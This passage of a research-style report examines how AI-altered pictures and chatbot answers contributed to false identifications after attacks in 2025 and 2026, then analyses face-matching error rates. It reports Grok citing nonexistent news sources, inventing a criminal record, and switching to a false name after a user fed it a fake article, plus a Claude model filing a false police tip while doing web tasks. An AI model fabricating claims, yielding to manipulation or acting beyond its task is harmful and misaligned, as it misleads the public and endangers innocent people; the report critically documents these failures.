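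The correct name came from ordinary reporting. Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem had said on the day of the shooting that a car had dragged the same agent the previous June. Court records of that incident named the injured officer as Jonathan Ross, and The Minnesota Star Tribune published his name on 8 January. PolitiFact and Lead Stories published corrections the same day, as did the Star Tribune in *Watch out for AI fakes and misinformation* (2026). Gizmodo's *Stop Using AI to Unmask the ICE Agent Who Killed Renee Good* (2026) reports that when a reporter asked the chatbot Gemini about one of the fake pictures of the agent, it said the picture was likely a real photograph.

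The crowd had the right name within about a day, but the attacks continued. Hillis describes users who accused the Star Tribune of covering up the truth even after several news outlets had named Ross. As with the Saudi man in Boston, the accusation was useful to people who already disliked its target.

At least one false identification that week did not rely on AI. Users circulated a picture of a man with a Nazi tattoo on his neck and said he was the agent. The Associated Press found that it came from a genuine video, posted two days before the shooting, of a different man outside a Minneapolis restaurant.

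### Where the name "Steve Grove" came from

The sources conflict on how the name arose, so it is unclear whether AI caused this misidentification or only illustrated it. NPR wrote that the name's origin was not immediately clear, and neither the Associated Press nor Thompson could establish it. But Cooper and Farid state as fact that someone uploaded the unmasked picture to a reverse image search, and that this led to the publisher being misidentified. They cite NPR, whose article mentions no such search.

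The face-search account seems to have begun as conjecture. According to Hillis, the disinformation researcher Renée DiResta told the publisher that users had "likely" unmasked the agent with AI and then run the invented face through search tools, which returned his name. Gizmodo had similarly written on 8 January that people "appear to be" putting the fakes through facial recognition and getting false matches, but added that the claim may instead have started with the newspaper publisher's name. The three sources for the face-search account amount to two guesses and one repetition, and none of them shows the search result or the first post to use the name.

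There is some circumstantial evidence that the name came from a face search on the AI pictures. Tuquero reports that the gun-shop owner resembles the man in the pictures, as someone found by a face search would. On this account, the search found the gun-shop owner, Steven Grove of Missouri, and users who then looked for a Steve Grove in Minneapolis found the publisher.

The name is slight evidence the other way. Most posts said "Steve", which the publisher goes by and the gun-shop owner says he never does. Someone could have posted the publisher's name as a guess, a joke or a smear. Other users could then have searched for pictures of Steve Grove and found a man in Missouri who looked about right.

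Both accounts require a coincidence. In one, a face search returned a man who happened to share a name with the head of the local newspaper. In the other, a man who already had that name happened to look like an invented face. Neither is as unlikely as it sounds, because a crowd can sift through many search results, or many men named Steve Grove, and keep the one that seems to fit. The face-search account is perhaps better because it explains why anybody thought of the name, but there is little evidence for it.

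If the face-search account is true, AI had a large causal role. Grok invented a face, the face search linked it to a real person, and without those two steps nobody would have accused either man, though they might have accused somebody else. If a person made up the name, AI had a smaller role. The pictures probably made the accusation more convincing and may have directed some of the abuse to Missouri, but they didn't create the accusation. The times of the earliest posts might settle this, because a post that named Grove before the first unmasked picture appeared would rule out the face-search account.

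The stronger claim, that Grok's pictures led to the misidentification, is entering the records that researchers use. *Incident 1334* (2026), an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, describes the pictures as "purportedly triggering" the misidentification. Its only listed source is the NPR article, which reports that the picture and the name circulated together but not that one led to the other.

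### Accusations that had another source

Federal agents shot and killed Alex Pretti in Minneapolis on 24 January 2026. Genuine but blurry video shows him falling to the ground beside an agent with a handgun. Someone used AI to sharpen a frame. Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* (2026) reports that in the altered image, one agent is missing his head and hands, and a leg has merged with a gun on the ground. Invented detail could mislead viewers here because officials disagreed about whether Pretti had brandished his gun before the agents shot him.

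People shared that picture thousands of times. NBC News' *AI-altored photos and videos of Minneapolis shootings blur reality* describes a Facebook post about the shooting that had more than 44 million views and a user-written note labelling it "AI-enhanced". The post may have used a different picture.

Neither source reports that the sharpened frame led anyone to accuse a particular agent. Posts on Instagram, Facebook and X did misidentify a conservative commentator as the agent who shot Pretti, but they used a real photograph, his profile picture. PolitiFact found that he was at home in Ohio at the time. One Instagram post accusing him had more than 45,000 views.

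The accusation and the AI pictures were also separate in the case of Nancy Guthrie, the 84-year-old mother of a television host, who disappeared from her home in Arizona on 31 January. On 10 February the FBI released door camera footage of a masked figure, and X users again asked Grok to remove the mask. One posted the result with the comment "Better than nothing", but Gizmodo points out that it was not. Another had Grok add a keffiyeh, a headscarf associated with Palestinians, so he could make the suspect fit whichever group he wanted to blame.

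Gizmodo doesn't report that any of these faces led to a name. Online sleuths did accuse Dominic Evans, a schoolteacher in Tucson. According to Newser's *Teacher Vilified by Online Sherlocks in Guthrie Case* (2026), a summary of a New York Times report, they suspected him because he played in a band with Guthrie's son-in-law, had an old record for minor offences, and because of something about his eyes. The article doesn't mention an AI picture.

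Strangers posted Evans's address and livestreamed his house. He and his wife hid in their bedroom with the lights off, kept their two sons away from home, and were worried enough that he took a short break from teaching. The local sheriff called what he was going through "horrible" and suggested he consider suing some of his accusers for libel. Evans was harmed at least as much as either Grove is known to have been, and the accusations against him, like the Tripathi rumour, were based on a personal connection and a supposed resemblance. Some accusers may also have looked at the faces Grok produced, but nothing in the reporting suggests that they did.

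### The right name with the wrong face

After a shooting at an In-N-Out Burger restaurant in Idaho on 1 August 2026, police named the gunman as Chad Williams, 24, who had killed himself. An X user posted what appeared to be a sharp picture of Williams holding a weapon and called it "enhanced". The post drew more than 1.4 million views, and the New York Post published the picture, crediting the user.

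Tuquero (2026), in *Alleged images of In-N-Out gunman Chad Williams have signs of AI manipulation*, found on Facebook and Reddit what looked like an earlier, blurrier version of an image alleged to show Williams. The sharper version had distorted hands, a wavy wall and forearms that joined the weapon at odd angles. The face also didn't match a photograph of Williams from a college he had attended, which ABC News published two days after the shooting. It is still unclear what the original picture showed, because a police spokesman could not immediately say whether the image in circulation was authentic.

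In this case, everyone had the correct name from the police but attached the wrong face to it. The obvious risks are that somebody who resembles the picture gets abuse, or that people compare it with the college photograph and decide that the police have the wrong man, as they did with Robinson. Tuquero reports neither. Williams was dead and the police had named him, so a crowd had little left to hunt for. The press still performed badly, because a newspaper with professional editors ran the picture even though the X user had said it was enhanced.

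### Altered and unaltered pictures in Kraków

In autumn 2026, a 24-year-old man, Michał Oksiński, killed six people in the main square of Kraków and later died in hospital. Full Fact's *Man pictured at anti-racism march is not the Krakow gunman* (2026) dates the attack to 7 November. The Irish news site The Journal gives 7 October, but this is probably a mistake, because it says the posts began circulating on the night of the attack, and one of them is from 8 November.

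In the Kraków case, both AI-altered and unaltered pictures misled people about the gunman. This makes the case more useful than a comparison between different attacks, because the event, the time and the platforms' rules were largely the same for both kinds of picture.

The altered pictures appeared in a collage that an Irish far-right activist posted as proof that Oksiński was a radical leftist. People reshared the post more than 4,500 times. One picture supposedly showed him in a gas mask and a red Polish army beret, holding a rainbow flag. Another showed him on the ground after police had shot him. The Journal reports that versions of both contain SynthID, an invisible watermark that some AI image generators add to their output.

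But the AI added very little to the argument. The blurry original, which was at least five years old and also in the collage, already showed the rainbow flag, so the activist could have made the same claim with it alone. The Journal points out that the man might have been waving the flag or about to burn it, and sharpening the picture doesn't show which. If anything, the sharpening removed information, because the software altered the army badge on the beret beyond recognition.

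The unaltered photograph had a worse effect, because a false caption led people to accuse an innocent man of mass murder. It showed him beside a "refugees welcome" banner at an anti-racism march in Łódź, Poland, in March 2026, and users circled him and said he was the gunman. The Polish outlet Konkret24 found clearer photographs of the march and then the man himself, who confirmed that he was the person in the picture. The AI-altered pictures supported the same political story with a dubious claim about the actual gunman's politics. This is only one case, and Full Fact gives no figure for how many people saw the march photograph, but the case doesn't suggest that AI was the main problem.

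### What case reports can establish

The reports on these six events describe six real people whom users wrongly presented as a killer or a kidnapper. Only the accusations against the two Groves involved an AI-made face, which is fewer than one would expect, since the events are in the record largely because of their AI pictures. Users accused the tattooed man, the commentator and the marcher with unaltered pictures, and the teacher mostly because of his acquaintances.

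Unaltered pictures can reach audiences similar in size to those of AI-altered ones. PolitiFact found an X post that passed off a real photograph of another woman as Renee Good. The New York Times' *ICE shootings have exposed how AI is deepening America's political crisis* gives audience figures for two false pictures of Pretti, one of which was an unaltered picture of somebody else.

| Picture | AI alteration reported? | Views |
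|---|---|---|
| The Pretti shooting (one Facebook post) | Yes | over 44 million |
| Idaho gunman with a weapon (one X post) | Likely | over 1.4 million |
| Someone else in a pink dress, passed off as Pretti | No | 1.4 million |
| "Unmasked" agent in the Good shooting (one X post) | Yes | over 1.3 million |
| Pretti helping two veterans | Likely | 1 million |
| Another woman passed off as Good (one X post) | No | over 600,000 |
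| Commentator accused of shooting Pretti (one Instagram post) | No | over 45,000 |

The Facebook post spread far more widely than any other example. Among the rest, the altered pictures tended to spread more widely than the unaltered ones, though the two groups overlap. Little can be concluded from this, because reporters picked most of these examples for having spread widely, and several show victims rather than suspects.

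The main weakness of case reports is how the cases are selected. Fact-checkers look for false claims that are spreading, and a database of AI incidents leaves out the schoolteacher in Tucson because nobody reported any AI in his case. A picture that twelve people saw and ignored doesn't get an article. If two altered faces lead to false accusations, the same two news stories appear whether users made ten such faces that year or ten thousand, but the risk per face is a thousand times higher in the first case. Case reports also miss some harm, since a person whom a few neighbours accuse in a private group may never speak to a reporter.

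Expert opinion has much the same problem, because nobody has counted the AI-altered pictures that did no damage. Giancarlo Fiorella of the investigative group Bellingcat is well placed to notice altered pictures. CP24's *Here’s how AI enhanced photos created fake news surrounding the Minnesota shootings* (2026) reports him as saying that the misuse of AI upscaling tools played a significant role in spreading misinformation after the Minneapolis shootings.

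Comparing the present with the past doesn't isolate the effect of AI either. The New York Times compares the Minneapolis falsehoods of 2026, which routinely reached millions, with those that followed the police killing of George Floyd in the same city in 2020. One notable video claiming that Floyd's death was fake got only 100 shares on Facebook. In 2020, AI image tools were not widely available, and social media companies paid large teams to find and counter falsehoods. Either difference could explain the gap. The photograph of someone else in a pink dress also reached 1.4 million views with no reported help from AI.

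Case reports are much better at showing that something can happen than how often it does. After the Kirk shooting, an invented face turned people against an official identification, and after the Good shooting, one circulated with an innocent man's name within hours. Measuring how often either happens would require a sample of altered images that isn't limited to those that caused scandals. Grok makes many such images in public replies, so researchers could collect every request to enhance or unmask a suspect after an attack and track what happened to each result, including those that had no effect.

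## Case reports of chatbots answering who did it

A chatbot's wrong answer reads just like a right one, whereas an AI-altered picture often contains visible errors, such as a melted badge or a missing hand. Journalists have collected wrong answers from chatbots after three attacks in 2025: the shooting of firefighters in Coeur d'Alene, Idaho, in June, the killing of Charlie Kirk in September, and the massacre at Bondi Beach in Sydney in December. In the two best-documented cases of a chatbot giving a false name, people had posted the name online before any chatbot is known to have repeated it.

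### The wrong suspects in the Kirk case

Michael Mallinson is a 77-year-old retired banker in Toronto. On 10 September 2025, his daughter called in a panic and told him to delete his social media accounts, according to an interview cited by the San Mateo Daily Journal. Thousands of posts were calling him a registered Democrat from Utah who had just shot Kirk. He said he had never heard of Kirk.

The accusation against Mallinson started on X, not with AI. The Salt Lake Tribune's *Canadian man falsely named as Charlie Kirk’s shooter on social media* (2025) traces it to an account called Fox 11 Reno, which posed as a Nevada television station, apparently to draw traffic to a phony news site. Mallinson resembles a man police briefly detained after the shooting, which seems to be why his photograph was used. Other users repeated the claim, citing "Fox." One post accusing him had nearly 3 million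 views, and PolitiFact quotes one with more than 992,000 that credited Fox News.

Users then asked Grok whether it was true. Some of its replies said the connection was unconfirmed or discredited, while others repeated the accusation, including one that said Mallinson "was apprehended at the scene". NewsGuard's *After Kirk Assassination, AI ‘Fact Checks’ Spread False Claims* (2025) quotes a reply that began "Based on verified reports from CNN, NYT, and Fox News" and named him as the alleged suspect, though none of the three had reported this.

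Grok's reply was worse than a copy of the crowd's claim because it gave three false sources, while the posts had given only one. Even a reader who ignored Grok's own opinion could have believed that three newsrooms had confirmed the name.

It's unclear how much harm Grok added. Strangers sent Mallinson abuse on Facebook, and he tried to remove himself from social media, although he used it in his work for patients with a rare form of arthritis. The posts accusing him had already gone viral without Grok's help, so most of this would probably have happened anyway. But at least some of the people who asked Grok must have had doubts, and a correct answer could have stopped them more easily than others from passing his name on. The argument that AI dampens errors depends on chatbots answering such questions well.

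CBS News found 10 Grok posts that misidentified the suspect before authorities released Tyler Robinson's name. It doesn't say whom the posts named, so some or all may have named Mallinson. Grok eventually posted that it had identified the wrong person, but by then that person's face and name were circulating on X. CBS News gives no total for Grok's answers about the suspect, so an error rate can't be calculated from the count.

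Google produced the one answer in the Kirk case that may have created an accusation rather than repeated one. Late on 11 September, a search for the name of the last person to ask Kirk a question brought up an AI Overview, the AI-written summary that Google sometimes puts above its search results. The summary identified him as the person of interest the FBI was looking for. By the next morning it no longer did. A Google spokesperson told CBS News that the system might have misinterpreted web content or missed some context. That is plausible, since many articles presumably mentioned both the questioner and the FBI's search. CBS News doesn't report that any users had accused him first. Only people who looked him up would have seen the summary, and nobody has published how many did.

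Many of the other errors concerned whether Kirk was dead. CBS News found a dozen cases in which Grok wrote, a day after the shooting, that he was alive. An X bot run by the AI search engine Perplexity described the shooting as a "hypothetical scenario" and suggested that a White House statement on his death was fabricated. The company later removed the bot and said it had lacked recent improvements. According to Futurism, Grok called the footage a meme video with edited effects, then wrote that official statements had confirmed the death, and the next morning wrote that Kirk was "alive and active".

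These answers accused nobody, but they are relevant to whether a chatbot can check an accusation. On 11 September, nobody outside the investigation knew who the gunman was, but Kirk's death was official and widely reported. If Grok could not reliably confirm that he was dead, there was little reason to expect it to find out that Mallinson had been in Toronto.

### An invented rescuer at Bondi Beach

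On 14 December 2025, two gunmen attacked a Hanukkah event at Bondi Beach and killed 15 people. A bystander, Ahmed al-Ahmed, wrestled a gun from one of them and suffered gunshot wounds. Grok told some users that the man seen on video taking the gun was "Edward Crabtree", a fictitious 43-year-old IT professional.

The name came from a website that imitated The Daily Aus, an Australian news outlet. The site published what it called an exclusive interview with Crabtree in hospital. According to EBU Spotlight's *The Bondi Beach terror attack*, someone had registered the site's address on the day of the attack through a privacy service in Iceland, and the supposed reporter's photograph changed every time the page was refreshed. Two AI text detectors rated the article as likely AI-written, according to Startup Daily's *How AI played a central role in spreading misinformation* (2025). Detectors make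 mistakes, and a person could have written the article in an hour, but AI probably made the hoax quicker to produce.

Grok therefore repeated the name but didn't invent it. The title of the AI Incident Database entry *Grok AI Reportedly Generated Fabricated Civilian Hero Identity During Bondi Beach Shooting* is wrong about this, although the entry's description mentions the fake article. The database's entry on "Steve Grove" had a similar fault.

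The times below show what a chatbot could have found in this case if it had looked. They come mostly from Startup Daily and from Indicator's *How the Crabtree conspiracy played out on X’s Community Notes*.

| Sydney time | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6:45 p.m. | Al-Ahmed disarms one of the gunmen |
| 9:46 p.m. | The fake article is on X by this time |
| About 11 p.m. | A television network has named al-Ahmed, and experts have called the website fake |
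| 12:25 a.m. | Grok first names Crabtree in a reply |
| The next hour or so | Grok names Crabtree to several more users |
| Later that night | Grok gives both names, then calls the Crabtree story "AI-generated fake news" |
| 4 a.m. | Grok names Crabtree again |

When Grok first gave the false name, the right one had been public for well over an hour. The article also contradicted itself and the known facts. AAP's *Website spreads falsehoods about Bondi Beach hero's identity* points out that the article dated the attack to Saturday afternoon, when it happened on Sunday evening. Net FM's *The sick trick played on the world hours after Bondi shooting* notes that the article also had the prime minister visiting Crabtree in hospital on Sunday morning, several hours before the shooting. Comparing the article with a single police statement would have shown that it was false.

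Grok had first given the right answer. Information Age's *Grok lies about Bondi Beach shooting* describes two users who objected to a viral post that celebrated al-Ahmed's bravery as representative of Islam. One asked Grok for the rescuer's real name, and it answered Ahmed. The second then gave it the contents of the fake article, and it switched to Crabtree. Other users tried similar things with varying success. Grok therefore not only searched badly but also abandoned a well-supported answer because a user supplied a worse one. That is a serious weakness in a manhunt, where some users badly want a particular person to be guilty.

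People used Grok's replies to support the rumour. Startup Daily describes a user who told others that the hero was called Edward, not Ahmed, and then asked Grok under the same post who Edward Crabtree was. The reply looked like outside confirmation. But Startup Daily doubts that Grok's false replies travelled far, and thinks that most people who asked Grok already believed the story. Indicator lists prominent human accounts, including Laura Loomer's, among those that falsely claimed al-Ahmed was Christian, native to Australia or both. Grok probably did less to spread the rumour than these accounts did.

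Grok also cast doubt on genuine pictures. AFP reports that it described the video of the rescue as an old clip of a man climbing a palm tree, "possibly to trim it". It misidentified al-Ahmed in a photograph as an Israeli hostage and described other footage of the attack as showing a tropical cyclone. Grok corrected the cyclone answer only after a user challenged it.

One such error did add to an accusation against a real person. Users claimed that a survivor with blood on his face was a "crisis actor", someone paid to pretend to be a victim, and they shared a Grok reply that wrongly labelled his photograph staged or fake. AFP, citing NewsGuard, says that some also circulated a fabricated image, made with a Google AI model, that showed someone painting the blood on.

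### The man who shared a gunman's name

At about 9:30 p.m. on the night of the attack, a 30-year-old Sydney man called Naveed Akram learned that people online were calling him one of the gunmen. He told AFP that he couldn't sleep that night (*Terrified Sydney man misidentified as Bondi shooter*). In a video the Pakistani consulate published, he begged people to report the accounts using his picture.

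One of the actual suspects was also called Naveed Akram. According to EBU Spotlight, drawing on the broadcaster DW, people searched Facebook for the gunman's name, found the other man's page and copied a 2019 photograph from it. The Sydney Morning Herald's *Fake hero, wrong suspect* (2025) reports that India-based accounts heavily promoted the claim and that CBS News picked it up.

None of these reports links AI to this accusation, which can be explained without it. The two Bondi stories were separate, though they are easily merged into one about a chatbot naming the wrong man. Grok spread the name of a rescuer who didn't exist, which mainly wronged al-Ahmed. In the other case, users found an innocent man through a search box, and strangers took him for a killer.

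A chatbot could have named the gunman correctly in this case without preventing the error. The crowd had the right name but attached it to the wrong person, and a chatbot that answered "Naveed Akram" would have sent people to the same Facebook page. To prevent the error, it would also have had to say that other people share the name, or that the younger gunman was in hospital under guard or care and could not be posting videos.

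*False claims misidentify men as Bondi Beach shooters*, a fact check by Wise, Atkinson and colleagues (2025), covers two other supposed attackers. One was a writer; someone had added a beard to his photographs and given him a false name. Wise and colleagues don't say whether this involved AI. The other was "David Cohen", whose Facebook profile had misspelled tabs and other signs of AI generation. Posts used the profile to claim that the gunman was really Cohen, a Jewish Israeli. As with Crabtree, AI seems to have been used to invent a person, though a profile with a face and a common name could still bring abuse to someone who matches it.

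### Invented details about the right man

On 29 June 2025, a gunman in Coeur d'Alene killed two firefighters and wounded another. Authorities named the suspect as Wess Roley, 20, whom they had found dead at the scene. The next day, an X user posted screenshots of Grok answers that attributed a criminal record to Roley: a 2024 arrest for attacking a woman with a knife, a guilty plea to misdemeanour assault, and a no-contact order prompted by threats against his family. One post resharing these claims had 1.8 million views.

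*Grok made up details about Idaho shooting suspect Wess Roley* (Tuquero, 2025) found no support for the details Grok gave about Roley. The sheriff's office ran a national check and found no criminal record. A lieutenant cautioned that courts sometimes seal juvenile records, but Roley was an adult in 2024, so that wouldn't explain why an arrest that year was missing. Local police had dealt with him five times, over trespassing and welfare checks, and the sheriff said his relatives hadn't requested any of the welfare checks.

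Tuquero also found no news report or court case from which Grok could have taken the story. That makes this the best evidence in the three cases that a chatbot made up a claim and didn't merely repeat one. (Roley's mother had once sought a protection order against his father, and Grok may have garbled this into an order against Roley himself. Tuquero doesn't suggest that, and it would leave the knife attack unexplained.)

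Nobody accused the wrong person, since the authorities had already released the right name. The invented record could still mislead people, because it implied that courts and police had known for a year that Roley was violent. The same kind of error would do far more damage in the hours before the police name anyone. People who suspect an innocent man often ask what else is known about him, and an invented assault conviction would make a weak resemblance look like strong evidence.

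### When chatbots got it right

There is also limited evidence of Grok giving accurate answers. It repeated the accusation against Mallinson, but also told some users that the accusation was unconfirmed or discredited. At Bondi it gave the right name before the fake article reached it, and later identified the article's website as a new one spreading misinformation. When Information Age asked Grok who had tackled the gunman, it named al-Ahmed and traced the Crabtree story to its source. Maldita.es' *Edward Crabtree es el nombre del hombre que se abalanzó sobre uno* (2025) also records that Grok named al-Ahmed after first spreading the false name.

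Grok accused Mallinson in some replies and defended him in others over the same few days. Neither theoretical argument predicts this mixture very well. The reply a user got may have depended on how they phrased the question, which posts Grok retrieved, or chance. The effect of such a chatbot on a crowd depends partly on which answers people share, since an accuser who gets a hedged answer can ask again and post only the reply that agrees with him.

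These better answers all come from Grok in 2025, but that probably reflects how people record chatbots' behaviour more than how chatbots behave. After the shootings in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, users spread the name of an Ontario woman with no connection to the attack. The police publicly rejected the claim and released a confirmed photograph of the shooter. An academic quoted in Calgary Journal's *Misinformation experts warn of dire consequences in online hunt for blame* (2026) blamed "biases and prejudices" for the spread of images of innocent transgender people. If a chatbot told anyone that week that the police had cleared the woman, there is probably no public record of the answer.

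Google's spokesperson told both CBS News and NewsGuard that the vast majority of queries about the Kirk shooting returned accurate answers. That could well be true, but Google included no figures. Even if 99 percent of answers were accurate, the errors could still do a lot of harm, because 10,000 out of every million readers would be misinformed.

### Chatbots in general, or mainly Grok?

The wrong suspects that reporters documented in these cases came from Grok and, in one instance, from Google's AI Overview. Grok's replies on X are public and searchable, which makes its errors easier to find, so these cases don't establish that it makes the most errors. Suppose that two chatbots each answer 10,000 questions about an attack and name an innocent man in 100 of the answers, but only one of them answers in public. A reporter might find ten of that chatbot's errors in an afternoon. The press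 would learn of the other's errors only when users shared them, and may find none.

On 18 July 2026, a Claude model made by the AI company Anthropic submitted a false tip through the Philadelphia police's page for unsolved murders, claiming to recall seeing someone who matched the description near the scene. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the model was generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages at the time. The tip named nobody and went to spam without reaching a detective. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September and told the police, who had not known about it, on 7 October. Although the model was not answering a member of the public, the case shows that AI errors outside public view can go unnoticed for more than two months.

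Onlookers see Grok's public replies too, so its prominence in the record is not purely a matter of bias. But they can also challenge its errors, which they can't do with answers they never see. Information Age reports that users corrected Grok repeatedly about al-Ahmed before its answers gradually improved.

There are other reasons to single out Grok. It draws on X posts, so during a manhunt its sources include the people making accusations. Hammond Pearce, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that every current platform risks factual errors, but that Grok carries more risk and has much more limited content moderation. He also mentioned instructions that steer it towards scepticism of mainstream media. If these affected its answers about Bondi, they would have been unhelpful, because mainstream media had the rescuer's name right. Pearce's opinion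 is informed, but he didn't present a comparison of the platforms.

Grok is not the only chatbot that gets breaking news wrong. Full Fact's *Grok and Google Lens AI overviews claim fake imagery shows Huntingdon train* (2025) reports that after a knife attack on a train near Huntingdon, England, in November 2025, Grok wrote that an AI-generated image of an injured passenger appeared to be genuine, and Google's picture-search tool described the same image as a still from a BBC report. Perplexity's bot got Kirk's death wrong, and Gemini misjudged a fake picture of the agent who shot Renee Good. A NewsGuard (2025) audit published a few days before the Kirk shooting found that ten chatbots repeated false claims about news topics 35 percent of the time on average. The case reports therefore support a fairly general claim that chatbots are unreliable in the first hours after an attack, but the evidence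 that they name innocent people as attackers mostly concerns Grok.

### What rules on faces, names and pictures would catch

Developers can stop chatbots from identifying people in photographs, naming private individuals as suspects, or editing pictures of real people. The cases above give some idea of how much each restriction would achieve in a manhunt.

A ban on identifying faces would have blocked only the end of Grok's reply. Grok didn't need to recognise Mallinson to name him, because the posts it read already named him. The reply ended by saying that one photograph appeared to show him at the scene and another was his profile picture. That amounted to matching two faces, and the match was wrong, since he was in Toronto.

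A ban on naming private individuals as suspects before the police do would have blocked the whole reply and the Google summary. It would not have affected the Crabtree answers, which concerned a rescuer, or the invented record of Roley, whom the authorities had named. Too broad a ban would also do harm, because a chatbot that refused to discuss Mallinson at all could not have told anyone that the claim about him was discredited. A better rule would forbid a chatbot to make an accusation but let it reject one or say that the police have named nobody.

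Grok's developer has changed its restrictions on editing pictures, though for reasons unrelated to manhunts. According to Associated Press' *Virginia files ‘spicy mode’ lawsuit against Elon Musk’s businesses*, Grok offered image generation and editing to all users from December 2025. By January 2026, people had used it to make so many fake sexualised images of real people that Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans. The developer then stopped non-paying users from generating or editing images. The company, then called xAI and now SpaceX Super Intelligence, says explicit images of real people made without their consent have no place in Grok, and it says it acts against accounts that try to create them.

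The January limit covered all editing by non-paying users, so it should have reduced the number of people who could ask Grok to unmask a suspect. But X users were again getting invented faces from Grok on 10 February, after the FBI released the door camera footage in the Guthrie case. The company's stated position on explicit images wouldn't have covered those requests, since an unmasked face is not sexual content.

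Virginia's lawsuit, one of two that US states filed in November 2026, alleges that most other major developers designed their products so that nobody could use them to make sexualised images. This is only one side's claim, and it does not show how those products respond to a request to unmask or name a suspect. The suit also quotes Grok's published instructions to "assume good intent". Assuming either good or bad intent is almost useless as a safeguard in a manhunt, because many of the people who asked Grok to unmask the agent or confirm Mallinson's name sincerely believed they were helping to catch a killer.

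## Laboratory tests of AI-made faces and face matching

People who ask a chatbot to unmask a suspect hope that someone will recognise the resulting face or that a face search will identify him. Researchers can test how often this works by hiding part of a known face, having a chatbot fill it in, and measuring how closely the result matches the original.

### How software compares two faces

Face-matching software uses a neural network to turn a picture of a face into a list of numbers called an embedding. ArcFace, a matcher common in research, normally produces 512 numbers. The individual numbers don't correspond to simple features such as the width of a nose. Developers train the network on photographs of many people, adjusting it until it produces similar lists for pictures of the same person and dissimilar lists for pictures of different people.

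To compare two lists, a and b, the software multiplies them entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides by the lengths of both lists:

similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (|a| × |b|)

The length |a| is the square root of the sum of a's squared entries. The similarity score always lies between −1 and 1. For example, the two-number lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96, because they point in nearly the same direction, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) score 0. Two photographs of strangers usually score near 0.

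Whoever runs the software sets a threshold, and the software counts any pair of faces that scores above it as a match. The false match rate is the share of pairs showing different people that the software counts as matches, and the false non-match rate is the share of pairs showing the same person that it does not. A higher threshold protects innocent people by lowering the false match rate, but it raises the false non-match rate, so the search misses more culprits.

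This method can only compare what is in the picture. A blurred photograph contains a little information about every part of the face, but a photograph of a masked man contains none about the shape of his mouth. His eyes, forehead and skin give clues to his age and sex, so a generative model can rule out many lower faces as implausible. A great many others would still fit the same eyes, and the model has to produce one of them. Better software could make the guess more lifelike, and perhaps a bit more accurate on average, but it can't recover a scar or a crooked tooth that the camera never recorded.

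### How close unmasked faces come

In March 2026, Cooper and Farid ran the most direct test of how accurately chatbots rebuild partly hidden faces. They gave chatbots 400 faces with half of each removed and images of 91 masked US senators, had them fill in the missing parts, and compared the results with real photographs. They tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, but Grok on only 80 faces.

| Pictures compared | Mean similarity |
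|---|---|
| Two real photographs of one person | 0.71 |
| A rebuilt face and the real person | 0.34 to 0.52 |
| Real photographs of two different people | 0.04 |

The rebuilt faces were clearly better than random. On average, they came 45 to 72 percent of the way from a stranger's score to that of a second real photograph. However, some of the similarity presumably comes from the half of the face the chatbots could see, so a score of 0.5 doesn't mean that the part they invented is half right.

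For someone trying to identify a suspect, the error rates matter more than the averages. Cooper and Farid estimated them at a strict threshold, where the software should mistake only one in a million pairs of strangers for the same person. At that threshold, ArcFace almost always matched a real photograph to the right person, but it missed 52 percent of the faces the chatbot had unmasked. A typical unmasked face therefore scores close to the threshold, so small differences in what the chatbot invents can affect whether the search finds the right man.

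Those differences arise even when the picture stays the same. Cooper and Farid had one senator's face rebuilt 100 times, and its similarity to the real face varied between attempts. A user who dislikes the first result can ask again, and one who already suspects somebody can stop when a result looks like that person. Making many versions and looking for what they have in common wouldn't solve this, because they are all guesses from one photograph and don't add evidence as more witnesses would.

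The test has the least data on Grok, the chatbot that made the unmasked pictures that circulated after the Good shooting. Senators may also be unusually easy subjects, because their photographs are all over the internet and a model could have learned their faces in training. If so, the results for an unknown federal agent would be worse.

### From error rates to innocent people

A face search compares one picture with millions of others, so it can return innocent people even when the false match rate is one in a million. If an index holds 10 million people, including the culprit, and the search returns everyone above the threshold for that rate, about 10 innocent people will match.

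A search with a real photograph of the culprit will almost certainly return him along with about 10 innocent people, so any given match has about a 9 percent chance of being him. A search with an AI-unmasked face returns him only 48 percent of the time. The chance that a given match is right then falls to 0.48/10.48, or about 5 percent, and just over half of such searches return only innocent people.

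The size of the index matters even more than the quality of the picture:

| People in the index | Innocent matches expected | Chance that a match is right, real photograph | Chance that a match is right, unmasked face |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | 50% | 32% |
| 10 million | 10 | 9% | 5% |
| 100 million | 100 | 1% | 0.5% |

All of these figures assume that the culprit is in the index. If he isn't, every match is wrong, however good the photograph.

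The fall from 9 to 5 percent understates what users lose by searching with an unmasked face, because they look at the top of the list rather than picking a match at random. A second real photograph of the culprit will usually score well above the threshold, so he should tend to rank above strangers who only just cleared it. With an unmasked face, his score is much like theirs, if he appears at all, so one of the ten strangers could easily come first.

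The estimate of ten innocent matches is uncertain because Cooper and Farid extrapolated their thresholds. Observing an error that happens once in a million comparisons takes many millions of comparisons, and 400 people, for example, make only 79,800 pairs. If close lookalikes are more common than the extrapolation implies, the real number of innocent matches is higher.

They also did not measure how often the rebuilt faces match strangers. The example uses the rate for real photographs, which could be too high or too low. A model that fills a gap with typical features might produce faces that resemble more people than a real face does. If rebuilt faces matched strangers twice as often as the example assumes, the 5 percent would fall to about 2 percent.

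NIST's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence tools for Image Processing for Facial Recognition* (2026), a warning to police examiners and others who use face recognition, lists "high scoring imposters" among the risks of searching with an AI-processed picture. It gives no rate for them and says there are no known studies of how widely investigators use such tools. It advises examiners who use them to compare each candidate with the original picture, never with the AI version.

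These numbers don't establish how the name "Steve Grove" arose in Minneapolis, but a face search would be an unsurprising source, since searching with an AI-unmasked face would be expected to return innocent men. Real services may behave differently from the example. Many always return the closest faces, even when none is close enough to count as a match.

### Sharpening a face that the camera did see

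Most general-purpose AI enhancement tools have failed to help face-matching software with blurred faces. Enhancement should work better on a blurred face than on a masked one, because a blur preserves some information about the features it obscures.

Norman and Farid (2024), in *An Investigation into the Impact of AI-Powered Image Enhancement on Forensic Facial Recognition*, tested whether AI could restore poor pictures without changing whose face they show. According to Biometric Update's *New international standard covers forensic biometrics in lab and field environments*, they ran 12 enhancement methods on two large sets of faces, one photographed and one computer-made, and used the face matchers ArcFace and FaceNet. In later work, they report that the methods failed to improve recognition when applied to every picture without selection.

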